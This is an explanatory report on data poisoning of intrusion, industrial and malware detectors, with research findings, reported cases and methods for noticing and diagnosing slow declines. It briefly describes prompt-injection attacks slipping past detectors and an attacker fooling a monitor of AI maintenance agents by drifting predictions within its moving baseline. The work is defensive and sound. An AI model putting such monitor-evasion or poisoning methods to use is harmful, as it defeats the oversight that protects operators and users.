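A lower threshold and a longer window both made poisoning harder in December. On the SWaT data, the threshold could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms, and longer windows reduced detection performance only slightly. Another test ran a short-window and a long-window detector side by side on artificial signals. For the larger of two attacks, poisoning just one detector took eight or five samples, depending on the detector, but poisoning both took 62.

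### When the plant reacts to the poison

Unlike recorded data, a working plant reacts to false readings. Its controllers adjust valves in response, which changes other readings and may cause an alarm or a shutdown before the attacker is ready. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues therefore tested the straight-line method on a simulated chemical plant in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022). The attacker in the test wanted to force the plant to shut down some time after the false readings had ended.

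The attacker needed two extra models, one to predict how the other sensors would respond to the poison and one to estimate the chance of a shutdown. The attacker sent poison only when that chance was low, and launched the attack only when it was high.

All four attacks succeeded, using four to eleven poison samples each. In three of them, the poisoned detector raised no alarm. In the fourth, alerts fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining ones came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help.

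The study also found that poisoning worked in most settings on two added water-distribution datasets, one simulated and one from a physical test plant. These results make the February finding hard to defend as a general claim about neural networks. They don't show that an ordinary criminal could do the same, because the attacker knew the detector in full, could simulate the plant's behaviour, and had time for slow calculations. Kravchik and colleagues note that the attack often needed more poison than there was original training data, and that drift in a real plant could undo the poisoning.

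The attacker's knowledge of the model mattered a good deal. On artificial signals, the researchers computed poison for an autoencoder and used it against a convolutional network, a different type of neural network. In all 70 settings, the poison failed to hide the attack, although it reduced the second network's error by a comparable amount. But poison computed for a short window usually worked on detectors with longer windows. Keeping the design secret therefore gives some protection, but probably not enough to rely on.

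### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

The attacker in those experiments had to get each sample past the detector. A simpler failure happens when an archive of supposedly normal data already contains attacks, perhaps because someone recorded the wrong start time for an incident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how much this affects eleven detectors on the SWaT data.

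Each detector trained on data that the researchers presented as normal. In one test they added randomly chosen attack records, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. In another they chose the attack records closest to the average of normal operation, and in a third they added random noise to normal records. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of data at one record per second.

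The table uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. The last column gives each detector's score under the contamination that lowered it most.

| Detector | What it uses to judge a reading | Missed-attack rate, clean data | F1, clean data | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 readings in a row | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
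| Local outlier factor | How crowded its neighbourhood is | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to neighbouring readings | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one reading | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | A boundary around normal data | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
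| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The main directions of variation | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram detector | The usual values of each measurement | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to groups of similar records | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust centre | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

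The detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours did best or nearly best on clean data and worst on contaminated data. At 1% random contamination, the nearest-neighbour detector's score had already fallen from 0.85 to 0.34. It fell because this detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so once the training data contain five records of a similar attack, the next such attack looks ordinary. All three neighbour-based detectors missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one setting.

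Isolation forests, histograms and PCA summarise the training data more broadly, so a few bad records change them less. Contamination did not worsen the isolation forest's performance, but it missed 42% of attacks even when its training data were clean. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class support vector machine as a compromise between stability and detection, on this dataset and with these settings.

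That recommendation needs some caution because nobody designed the contamination to defeat a particular detector. PCA performed well here, but in the Abilene experiments, junk traffic designed to exploit its weakness caused it to miss a much larger share of attacks.

The test's design could also exaggerate or understate the damage. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers split the records at random, so of two records taken a second apart during one attack, one could end up in the training data and the other in the test data. A neighbour-based detector would then be tested on a near-copy of an attack it had learned as normal, which probably makes its collapse look worse than it would be with a new attack. The researchers also reset every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which could understate the damage for the many operators who don't have such data.

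Random noise did little harm, but the researchers tried only one strength. None of these tests introduced bad data gradually. They show how sensitive each design is to bad data already in the training set, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to put it there.

### Network detectors that keep old examples

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* tested what happens if an attacker can edit the stored examples that a network detector mixes into each update. The detector learned from a public dataset of labelled network traffic in four rounds, each with new types of traffic. After each round, it stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples of each type.

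In one attack, the researchers gave every stored example a wrong label, and accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% even with the smallest store. The study's 1% "poisoning budget" for this attack is the share of past traffic kept in the store, not the share of stored examples that were mislabelled.

The set-up also made a collapse likely. Harmless traffic appeared as new data only in the first round, so the detector's later examples of it all came from the corrupted store. A real network produces harmless traffic every day, and correct examples of that traffic would probably limit the damage.

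The other attack was a backdoor. The attacker changed the packet timing in some stored examples and labelled them harmless, so that the detector would learn to pass later attacks with the same timing. The detector's overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but in six of nine measurements it passed between 95% and 100% of the attack examples with this timing.

The other three measurements gave impossible success rates, between 150% and 220%, because the calculation also counted errors from other causes, including poison left in the test data from earlier rounds. The backdoor very probably worked, but the exact rates are unreliable. An average that counted every type of traffic equally did fall, from 0.996 to 0.893 with the largest store, so someone who checked each type separately might have noticed a problem.

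This experiment supports the idea that stored data can carry corruption into later updates, but it doesn't measure how long one corruption would last, because the attacker corrupted the store again after each round. The attack also requires write access to the store, which sending traffic to a public server does not provide. For an operator with this kind of detector, who can alter data matters more than who can send it.

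### Malware classifiers

Malware classifiers are vulnerable by most of the exposure criteria because they rely on public file-sharing services, frequent retraining and automatic labels. One person can also submit files through several accounts, which makes it harder to limit how much each source contributes.

In the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, disguised malware did serious damage only when it was labeled "harmless". A vendor should therefore ask how easily disguised malware could receive that label, and whether anything would later correct the label. Because the experiment had only one round, it doesn't show how well a slow campaign would work against a vendor that regularly relabels old files.

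### Reported cases

The best-documented real attempts targeted Gmail's spam filter. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who then led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that advanced spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He described at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that people tried, because Google could see the reports arriving, but much weaker evidence about the effect, because he doesn't report how much more spam got through. These attempts were also large bursts that Google noticed, not slow campaigns that escaped attention.

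In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused the Russian antivirus company of secretly trying to make rivals' products flag harmless files as malicious. They said that engineers had added malicious-looking code to common files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service security companies use to share files and verdicts. Kaspersky denied running any such campaign. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had earlier told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause false alarms in their products, but they did not comment on whether Kaspersky was responsible.

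An open demonstration by Kaspersky, also described by Reuters, is easier to verify. Around 2010, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had flagged them too. This shows that a false label could spread through the industry, but some companies may have copied the verdict, so it doesn't necessarily show that a machine-learning model learned it. The aim in both stories was to cause false alarms, not missed attacks.

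The US research organisation MITRE lists the third case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many similar samples submitted to a file-sharing platform in a short time. A tool that rewrites program code had produced the samples, and some of them would not run but still counted as members of the family.

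The files are solid evidence that someone uploaded a large number of altered samples to the platform. ATLAS calls the case poisoning, but the record doesn't show who did it, why, or whether any detector became worse. Someone testing a code-rewriting tool could have left much the same evidence.

None of these cases documents a detector that slowly began to miss more attacks because of an outsider's data. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, since a successful slow attack would be hard to notice and a company might not publish it. But nobody can estimate from these cases how common such attacks are. Patel reports that the F-Secure researchers had no real poisoned models to study in 2021 and had to create their own.

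### Would a real attacker do this?

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of adversaries' military AI. He recommends poisoning it gradually to avoid detection, and warns that China and Russia could do the same to American systems.

Conti's argument is about strategy and cites no poisoning incident or experiment. He claims that rivals are actively developing poisoning techniques but gives no evidence that they have used them. He is more careful about results in one passage, where he writes that corrupted data may make mistakes more likely but can't guarantee them. He considers a recruited insider the most reliable way to deliver the poisoned data. That is plausible, but an insider with such access could probably also steal the model, change it directly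 or switch off its alarms.

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues, using cases from industry, that real attackers mostly defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Some phishing pages, for example, got past a detector by blurring or cropping a company's logo. Such cases are better evidence about real attackers than a laboratory attack with full knowledge of the model, although much of this evidence concerns evasion rather than poisoning.

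These doubts apply less to simple poisoning. Spammers who click "not spam" thousands of times don't need to calculate anything, and the random contamination in the SWaT study required no knowledge of the detector. Public feedback buttons, file-sharing services and badly labelled archives can therefore still be a concern even if attackers rarely compute optimal poison.

For most intruders, though, slow poisoning doesn't seem worth the effort. They would have to supply data for weeks or months without knowing whether the model had shifted enough, when a stolen password or a repackaged file might work the same day. This conclusion is based on reasoning about effort, not on measurements, but it fits the few cases on record.

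Poisoning makes more sense when evasion is difficult and the attacker can wait. Kravchik and colleagues make this case for industrial plants, where false readings have to remain consistent with the physical process and an attacker who controls only a few sensors may struggle to hide a damaging attack. They also note that state-sponsored groups often target such plants. Spammers also have reason to persist, because poisoning costs little and a small improvement adds up over millions of messages. The company in the running example probably faces more danger from ordinary evasion, unless it has something that a patient attacker would want to reach repeatedly for months.

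## Noticing a slow decline

Every Monday, the company in the running example gets a report on its intrusion detector. It lists the week's alarms and false alarms, along with the new model's accuracy on a test set, and compares these figures with recent weeks. If the missed-attack rate climbed from 4% to 8% over 20 weeks, the report could still look normal every week for several independent reasons, so fixing only one is not enough.

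### Missed attacks produce no labels

The company's analysts mostly label connections that raised an alarm, so the company may not learn of a missed attack until a customer or the police report it months later, if it learns of it at all.

Suppose 100 attacks reach the network each month, and someone eventually discovers one in ten of those the detector missed. If the true missed-attack rate rose from 4% to 8%, the rate in the company's records would rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. Known misses would increase from about five a year to ten, while confirmed attacks among the alarms would fall from 96 a month to 92. A manager could easily mistake that drop for a slightly quieter period.

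Searching unflagged traffic at random is slow. In the earlier table of 100,000 connections, the January detector missed 50 attacks and passed 98,010 harmless connections, so a reviewer would have to check about 1,960 unflagged connections to find one attack. At two minutes each, that would take about 65 hours. Reviewing connections that scored just below the alarm threshold should find more attacks, but it would miss those that the detector now scores as perfectly ordinary.

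Attacks that get past a detector can work about as often as those it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which text planted in a document hijacks a language model. Two production detectors confidently let some attacks through, and those attacks worked on the target models 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks the detectors caught.

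Labels can arrive too late to reveal a slow decline. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used mental-health data to simulate a classifier in decline. An alarm based on labels went off soon after the decline began if the labels arrived immediately. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in that field, it never went off during the simulation. Alarms based only on the classifier's inputs needed no labels, but they sometimes went off before any drift and did not track its size.

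*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising label-free method, which looks for disagreement between models and rarely raises an alarm over harmless changes. Poisoning may still defeat it. Successful poison puts examples resembling the planned attack into the training data, so models trained on that data may all classify the attack as harmless.

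### The test data contain the same errors

The company holds back a fifth of the week's labelled data from training and tests each new model on it. This is a standard way to check that a model generalizes beyond its training examples, but it does not check whether the data are correct, because any poison in the stream enters both the training and test portions.

Suppose the held-back data contain 1,000 attacks, 20 of which use a new method that the current detector misses. These 20 raised no alarm, so the system labelled them harmless. The new model misses them too, along with 40 of the other 980. Its true missed-attack rate is 6%, but the measured rate is 4.1% (40 out of 980) because the test counts the 20 as harmless connections that the model classified correctly.

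Buying labels from outside doesn't necessarily help. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who modify files so that antivirus products mislabel them and the wrong labels enter the training data of malware detectors. With labels combined from 13 antivirus engines, the attack's average success rate across eight detectors was 56% in one setting and 92% in another. A test set labeled by the same engines would contain the same mistakes.

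The remedy is a fixed test set of labelled examples that come from a trusted source and never from the live stream. The company could build it from attacks its staff carried out on a copy of the network, together with harmless traffic from machines they control. The staff know the right label for each example because they produced it. The retraining system should be able to read the test results but not change the set.

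### Averages hide the loss of one kind of attack

A detector can score well overall on a clean test set and still fail on the one method that matters to an attacker. In the earlier data-smuggling example, missing every attack of one kind added only 19 misses per 1,000 attacks. Research on this problem goes back to *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced attacks on a natural group of inputs, such as one type of image or one demographic group in census records. A subpopulation attack also works on new members of the group, whereas a targeted attack in the older sense affects a few inputs the attacker picked in advance. Unlike a backdoor, a subpopulation attack needs no trigger.

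Jagielski and colleagues measure target damage, which is the increase in the error rate on the chosen group, and collateral damage, which is the increase everywhere else. A good attack causes a lot of target damage and little collateral damage.

Their simplest method needs no access to the victim's model or training data. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model, and sorts the examples into about 100 groups by how the substitute represents them internally. The attacker then picks a group and adds copies of its members, all with the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, adding 126 such images to a clean training set of 25,000, or about half a percent, produced a 74% error rate on one group. For the five worst-hit groups in attacks on the same type of model, collateral damage averaged 1.3 percentage points.

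Some groups are much easier to attack than others. Jagielski and colleagues found that many resisted attack, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that susceptibility still varied widely under stronger attacks. An average over all groups also hides which ones are most at risk. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes similar selective damage from malicious code inside a training system, without poisoned data, and notes that the resulting model passes standard validation.

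The clearest evidence on malware detection comes from *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), in which 99 classifiers were trained on data containing disguised malware. The disguised files made up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data, and the fraction of them labelled "harmless" ranged from none to all. Without poisoning, 26% of disguised malware got past the classifier. This share was clearly higher whenever at least a fifth of the disguised training files had the wrong label. But the F1 score on the ordinary test set, which was 0.996 without poisoning, stayed between 0.989 and 0.997 for all 99 classifiers. According to the study, only a test designed to look for this problem would reveal it.

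Those F1 scores overstate the classifier's performance because the dataset contained many similar files from a few malware families. On a second, more varied dataset, the same unpoisoned classifier scored 0.43. The near-duplicates probably made the ordinary test too easy to show much damage of any kind. A company's own test set may have the same problem, since it may also consist largely of variations on a few common attacks.

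Jagielski and colleagues also proved the impossibility result that the NIST taxonomy cites. Suppose a learning algorithm's output for each group depends only on the training examples from that group. If an attacker adds as many false examples to a group as there are genuine ones, the algorithm cannot distinguish the genuine examples from the false ones. With n training examples in k groups, n/k false examples are enough to do this to at least one group. The proof covers only purely automatic defences. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully labelled validation set could overcome this limit, but someone has to know which groups an attacker might choose.

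For the company, this means reporting the missed-attack rate separately for password guessing, network scans, data theft and every other method it cares about.

### How many attacks it takes to see a change

Even with perfect labels, chance makes small changes hard to see. Suppose the company wants to know whether its missed-attack rate has risen from 4% to 8%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rate is still 4%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate is now 8%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in its statistics handbook, gives the number of attacks needed:

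N = ((1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.04)²

N = ((0.322 + 0.228) / 0.04)² ≈ 190

The square roots measure how much a result varies by chance at each rate. The multiplier 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of noticing a real rise, and the 0.04 in the denominator is the size of that rise. With 190 attacks, the company would expect about 8 misses at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and it would raise an alarm at 13 or more. A standard correction for small counts adds 25 attacks, bringing the total to about 215.

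An organisation that confirms five attacks a month would need 38 months to collect 190, or 43 months with the correction. The decline in the example took 20 weeks, during which the organisation would confirm about 23 attacks. It would expect one or two misses among them, compared with one if nothing had changed. No statistical method can reliably distinguish those two cases.

The calculation also assumes that the 190 attacks are a fair sample of all attacks, including the missed ones. Attacks that analysts confirm after an alarm are not a fair sample, because the detector caught all of them. An organisation of this size therefore can't monitor its missed-attack rate through real incidents and has to run its own test attacks.

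Checking ten kinds of attack to the same standard would take 190 examples of each. But a loss confined to one kind of attack is often large, and large losses take fewer examples to detect. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives a rule of thumb that if 3/p tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. So if the detector catches all of 30 varied examples of one kind of attack, it probably misses fewer than 10% of attacks of that kind. Thirty copies of the same attack would be much weaker evidence.

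### Baselines that move with the decline

Many monitoring systems compare the latest result with recent weeks, because comparing it with a fixed baseline would keep raising alarms over seasonal changes and new equipment. Suppose the company's alarm fires when the detection rate (the share of attacks caught) falls one percentage point below the mean of the previous four weeks. The detection rate starts at 96% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. The table leaves out chance variation.

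| Week | Detection rate | Mean of previous four weeks | Gap to that mean | Gap to the fixed 96% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.8% | 96.00% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 95.6% | 95.95% | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 95.4% | 95.85% | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 95.70% | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 95.50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 92.50% | 0.50 | 4.0 |

From the fourth week on, the detection rate stays 0.5 points below its moving mean, because the mean falls just as fast. The alarm never fires, even after misses have doubled. Measured against the original 96%, the drop reaches one point in week five.

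The data in the previous four weeks' mean are, on average, two and a half weeks old, so the gap is two and a half times the weekly decline. This alarm can detect only declines of at least 0.4 points a week. Averaging over nine weeks would lower the limit to 0.2 points, but a slower decline would still go undetected.

Even with a fixed baseline, a rise in misses can be due to chance. By NIST's formula, noticing a rise from 4% to 5% takes about 2,560 fresh attacks. A fixed test set makes the comparison much easier because every version of the detector faces the same attacks. Suppose the new version misses ten attacks that the January version caught, and catches none that the January version missed. If each change were equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, all ten would be misses only about once in 1,000 tries.

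An experiment in *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, November 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a moving baseline. The paper presents a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. A model predicts a machine's remaining life from sensor readings, and the monitor checks each prediction against the last 30 it accepted. Remaining life can't rise, and it should fall by no more than one cycle for each cycle the machine operates. The monitor sends suspicious predictions to a person and keeps them out of its history.

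The attacker alters sensor readings, not training data, to make a healthy machine appear to need urgent maintenance. On simulated jet engines, an attacker with a single attempt could do this undetected for 4.6% of the sensor records from healthy engines. A patient attacker moved the prediction a little at a time, within the range the monitor permitted. The monitor added each accepted prediction to its history, so the range moved too. This attacker succeeded on 63.8% of the healthy records, and the monitor did not catch the attack on any engine before it did harm. When the history held only five predictions, the attacker succeeded on 86.8% of the healthy records.

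Arunkumar and colleagues then tried updating the reference only at inspections. The patient attacker's success fell to 48.0% with an inspection every 25 cycles, but was 65.5% with one every 50. The second figure is slightly higher than with the moving history because the old reference no longer matched the machine and the permitted range had to be wider. Both figures are upper limits, since the simulated attacker could choose the most damaging prediction within reach at every step.

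A fixed baseline can therefore become too old to be useful. The company should replace it occasionally, but a person should make that decision after independently checking the new baseline. The baseline should never be updated automatically from data the detector has accepted.

### Adding up small deviations

If misses are slightly above normal in most weeks, each week may look unremarkable on its own even though the overall pattern is unusual. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the deviations from normal and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for monitoring industrial processes.

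Suppose the company runs 100 fresh test attacks a week, and the detector normally misses four. After each week, the company updates the total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + misses − 4 − k)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. The allowance k stops S from growing when misses are only slightly above normal. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, recommends setting k to half the increase the operator wants to detect. To detect an increase of two misses a week, the company sets k to 1 and so subtracts 5 from each week's count. It sets h to 10.

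If the weekly misses are 5, 7, 4, 8, 7, 6 and 9, the running total goes 0, 2, 1, 4, 6, 7, 11, and the alarm goes off in the seventh week. The highest count, 9, would be unusual at the old rate, but the alarm depends just as much on the weeks before it.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, treats this trade-off as the basic problem of the field. The company's settings correspond roughly to a standard case in the documentation for SigmaXL, a statistics program, because the weekly count varies by about two misses either way. If the missed-attack rate jumps from 4% to 6%, the alarm takes 10.4 weeks on average. Starting S at half the threshold instead of zero cuts this to 6.4 weeks if the problem already exists when monitoring begins. It also makes false alarms slightly more frequent, at about one every 430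 weeks.

The real false alarm rate would be higher, because these figures assume that results follow a bell curve. Counts that average four have more high values than a bell curve would produce. The company could set the threshold more accurately by simulating a few thousand years of weekly results at a constant 4%.

A slow decline takes longer to detect than a jump. If misses rise by 0.2 per 100 attacks each week, S doesn't grow steadily until after the fifth week. Ignoring random variation, S passes 10 in week 15, when the missed-attack rate has reached 7%. That is late, but the alarm based on the previous four weeks would never have gone off.

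As *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) recounts, Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest possible for a given rate of false alarms, as false alarms become rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the delay is exactly the shortest possible. Both results assume that the change happens at one moment and that the operator knows how the data behave before and after it. Gradual poisoning breaks both assumptions, so these results don't prove that CUSUM is the best choice for this task, though it is still a sensible one.

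It also can't make up for a shortage of labels. If the only data are five attacks a month, a running total grows slowly too. Where labels already exist, the method takes almost no extra work. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested a close relative of CUSUM on a system that reuses stored answers for similar questions. The monitor used only labels the system already collected. It detected a shift at one company and raised no false alarm at another. It compared new data with a rate fixed at training time, so it avoided the moving-baseline problem.

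### Drift too slow for the monitor

The robot experiments in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, published in March 2026, also show what determines the slowest drift a monitor can detect. Zhe Hong corrupted the simulated robots' observations rather than their training data, so the results bear on monitoring in general but do not test poisoning.

The four robots ran on policies they had already learned. A separate model predicted each robot's next observation, and monitors checked for growing prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily increasing error to the robot's velocity readings. Hong repeated this at 16 rates of drift with three kinds of monitor, and ran 80 trials of each combination.

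As the drift got faster, all three kinds of monitor went from detecting it in almost no trials to detecting it in almost all of them over a narrow range of rates. This threshold depended on the robot and the monitor's settings, and varied by about a factor of ten within one kind of monitor. Making the prediction model larger and more accurate hardly changed it. An operator therefore can't assume that a better model will detect slower drift, and has to measure the threshold by introducing drift on purpose.

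None of the monitors ever detected an error that swung back and forth around zero, even a large one. Hong explains that the swings cancelled out over each cycle. This failure probably matters less for poisoning, because someone who wants a detector to miss attacks next month needs a shift that lasts.

Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. CUSUM assumes a stable starting point, but the prediction errors were unstable even in normal operation. Live figures from a company network, such as alarms per day or average scores, are similarly unstable, so a running total should use results from test attacks, which the company controls, rather than raw statistics from live traffic.

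### A weekly routine and its cost

A workable routine combines a fixed test set, separate results for each kind of attack, and a running total from fresh attacks. The hours below are illustrative. They assume staff need 15 minutes to create and check each example for the fixed set and five minutes to run each fresh attack with partly automated tools.

| Task | How often | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
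| Build a fixed set of 1,000 attacks, 100 of each of ten kinds | Once | 250 |
| Run the January, current and new models on the set and review every attack that a newer model misses and the January model caught | Weekly | 52 |
| Run 100 fresh attacks on a copy of the network and update the CUSUM | Weekly | 433 |
| Add a dated batch of 100 new attacks to the fixed set | Quarterly | 100 |

This comes to 835 hours in the first year and 585 hours, or about a third of a full-time job, in each later year. The computing cost should be small by comparison, since the models only have to classify a few thousand examples a week.

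The weekly comparison should take place before the new model goes into service, using the alarm threshold it will have in service. A change in threshold can cause much of the damage, as the malware experiment by Dolejš and colleagues showed. The set also needs harmless traffic, because without it a model that raised an alarm at everything would get a perfect score.

Some verdicts will change at every retraining even if nobody has poisoned the data. The company can measure this by training the January model several times on the same January data, with different random starting values, and counting how many attacks of each kind change from caught to missed. It can then set the alarm for each kind just above that count. For the whole set of 1,000 attacks, the one-point limit in the table of baselines corresponds to a loss of ten.

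The company should keep the old test batches when it adds new ones, and report the results for each separately. If the detector does well on this quarter's attacks but worse on last January's, a combined score could hide the loss. The company may eventually retire attacks that nobody uses any more, but it should record the decision to do so.

The fresh attacks take the most time. Running 25 a week instead of 100 would save about 325 hours a year, but the company would then take about ten weeks, on average, to notice a sudden rise from 4% to 8%, and would get more false alarms because the counts are small. An organisation that can't spare even that much time could drop the fresh attacks and keep the weekly comparison, which takes about an hour a week once the set exists. It could also ask its vendor for missed-attack rates by kind of attack, measured against a fixed baseline. A vendor with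 200 customers who each confirm five attacks a month sees 1,000 a month, although the product will have caught most of those too.

The routine can detect a decline only on the kinds of attack in its test set, and an attacker who learned what was in the set could choose a method outside it. Access to the test set should therefore be as limited as access to the training data. When an alarm goes off, the company should stop installing new models and preserve the old ones with their training data, because the alarm shows that performance has fallen but not whether an attacker or ordinary drift caused it.

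## Deciding whether an attacker caused the decline

The company's alarm goes off in July. Its staff have stopped installing new models, and they still have the January model, the July model, the training data and the fixed test set. They need to find out whether the attacks changed, an update went wrong or someone poisoned the data. It makes sense to start with the quickest test, which takes minutes, because later ones can take days of computing and the cause is often mundane.

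### Two models and two test sets

The staff run both models on the old fixed test set and on a recent set of labelled attacks. The recent labels have to come from outside the detector, for example from the latest batch of staff attacks, because labels from the live stream may share the training data's errors. The table gives the share of attacks each model catches.

| | Old fixed test set | Recent labelled attacks |
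|---|---|---|
| January model | 96% | 88% |
| July model | 89% | 90% |

The January model has not changed, so its fall from 96% to 88% means that the attacks have. That is drift. The old test set has not changed either, so the fall from 96% to 89% between the models means that something in training made the detector worse at attacks it used to catch. On recent attacks alone, the July model looks like a small improvement. (If the recent batch contains only 100 attacks, that improvement is two attacks and could easily be chance.)

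Other results would point elsewhere.

| January model, old and recent | July model, old and recent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, 88% | 96%, 95% | Drift, which retraining has mostly corrected |
| 96%, 88% | 96%, 88% | Drift that retraining has not corrected, perhaps because the new attacks are rare or wrongly labelled in the training data |
| 96%, 96% | 89%, 89% | A training problem, such as poison, labelling mistakes or a faulty update |
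| 89%, 81% | 89%, 83% | A change in the test itself, since the January model no longer reproduces its own January result |

The staff should draw up the same table for false alarms. If the July model misses more attacks but also raises fewer false alarms, its threshold may have moved. Retesting it at the January model's false alarm rate would show how much of the decline is due to the threshold.

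### Ordinary forgetting

The company's new model does worse on old attacks, which could result from poisoning or from forgetting, in which an update adjusts the model to recent data and degrades some of what it had learned before. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens without deliberate poisoning in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They updated several Android malware detectors in stages, and up to 3–6% of the malware a detector had previously caught got past it after an update.

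A negative flip is an attack that the old model caught and the new model misses, and a positive flip is the reverse. The fall in accuracy is the rate of negative flips minus the rate of positive flips, so a small fall can hide many new misses. In the company's set of 1,000 old attacks, the January model missed 40 and the July model misses 110. The July model therefore has at least 70 new misses, and as many as 110 if it now catches all 40 that the January model missed.

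That is more than Ghiani and colleagues found, but their figure covers single updates and the company has made about 25 since January, so the total alone can't rule out forgetting. Investigators can learn more from which attacks the detector now misses. Forgetting is a good explanation if the method those attacks use has disappeared from recent training data. It is a much weaker one if the recent data contain plenty of correctly labelled examples of the method.

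Putting the old examples back and retraining doesn't establish whether an attacker caused the decline. It should reverse forgetting, but the extra clean data may also dilute poison enough to restore the lost detections.

### Retraining without one source or one month

The next test is to retrain the July model nine times, leaving out one of the company's three data sources or one of the six months of data each time. If the detection rate on old attacks returns to 95% without the vendor's feed and stays near 89% in the other eight versions, something in the feed is probably responsible.

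Random variation between training runs makes small differences harder to interpret. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) models the result of one training run as the average result for that training data plus a random error. All test examples in a run share the same trained model, so their errors are correlated. Testing on 1,000 attacks therefore can't make up for having only one run.

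Suppose the detection rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The company trains one model on all the data and one for each of the nine omissions. Even if every source and month is harmless, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one omission will seem to improve detection by two points or more. Averaging ten runs of each version cuts the standard error of a difference from 1.4 points to 0.45, so a two-point improvement is then unlikely to be due to chance.

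Real variation can be much larger. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues ran one retraining set-up in three blocks of 30 simulated traffic streams that differed only in their random draws. Retraining reduced balanced accuracy by an average of 1.6 points in one block, 2.0 in another and 5.0 in the third. In the worst block, the median stream lost 2.4 points, but seven of the 30 lost more than ten because a new model occasionally collapsed.

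In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) use a statistical test of whether removing the data changes the result by more than training randomness would. They note that measuring this directly takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the data, and propose estimating it from a single run instead. Removing a whole source should have a larger effect than removing a single example, so the company can probably manage with fewer retrainings.

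Pairing the runs also helps. In an experiment on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) left out 50 training examples one at a time and repeated this with 50 random seeds. Within each seed, all the models had the same starting values and data order, which removed much of the noise from the comparison. The experiment still took 2,550 training runs, including one per seed with nothing left out. On the same basis, the company's nine omissions with ten seeds would take 100 runs, or about four days if each takes an hour.

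Leaving out a large source gives the detector less data to learn from, so the staff need to compare each omission with removing the same number of examples at random. If the detector labels its own training data, poison from March may have caused wrong labels in April and May, and removing only the March data won't remove those labels. If the attacker sent similar poison through two sources, leaving out only one may change little.

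Even a clear result shows only that the detector does better without certain data. A bad batch of labels from an honest supplier would produce the same result.

### Testing a single error

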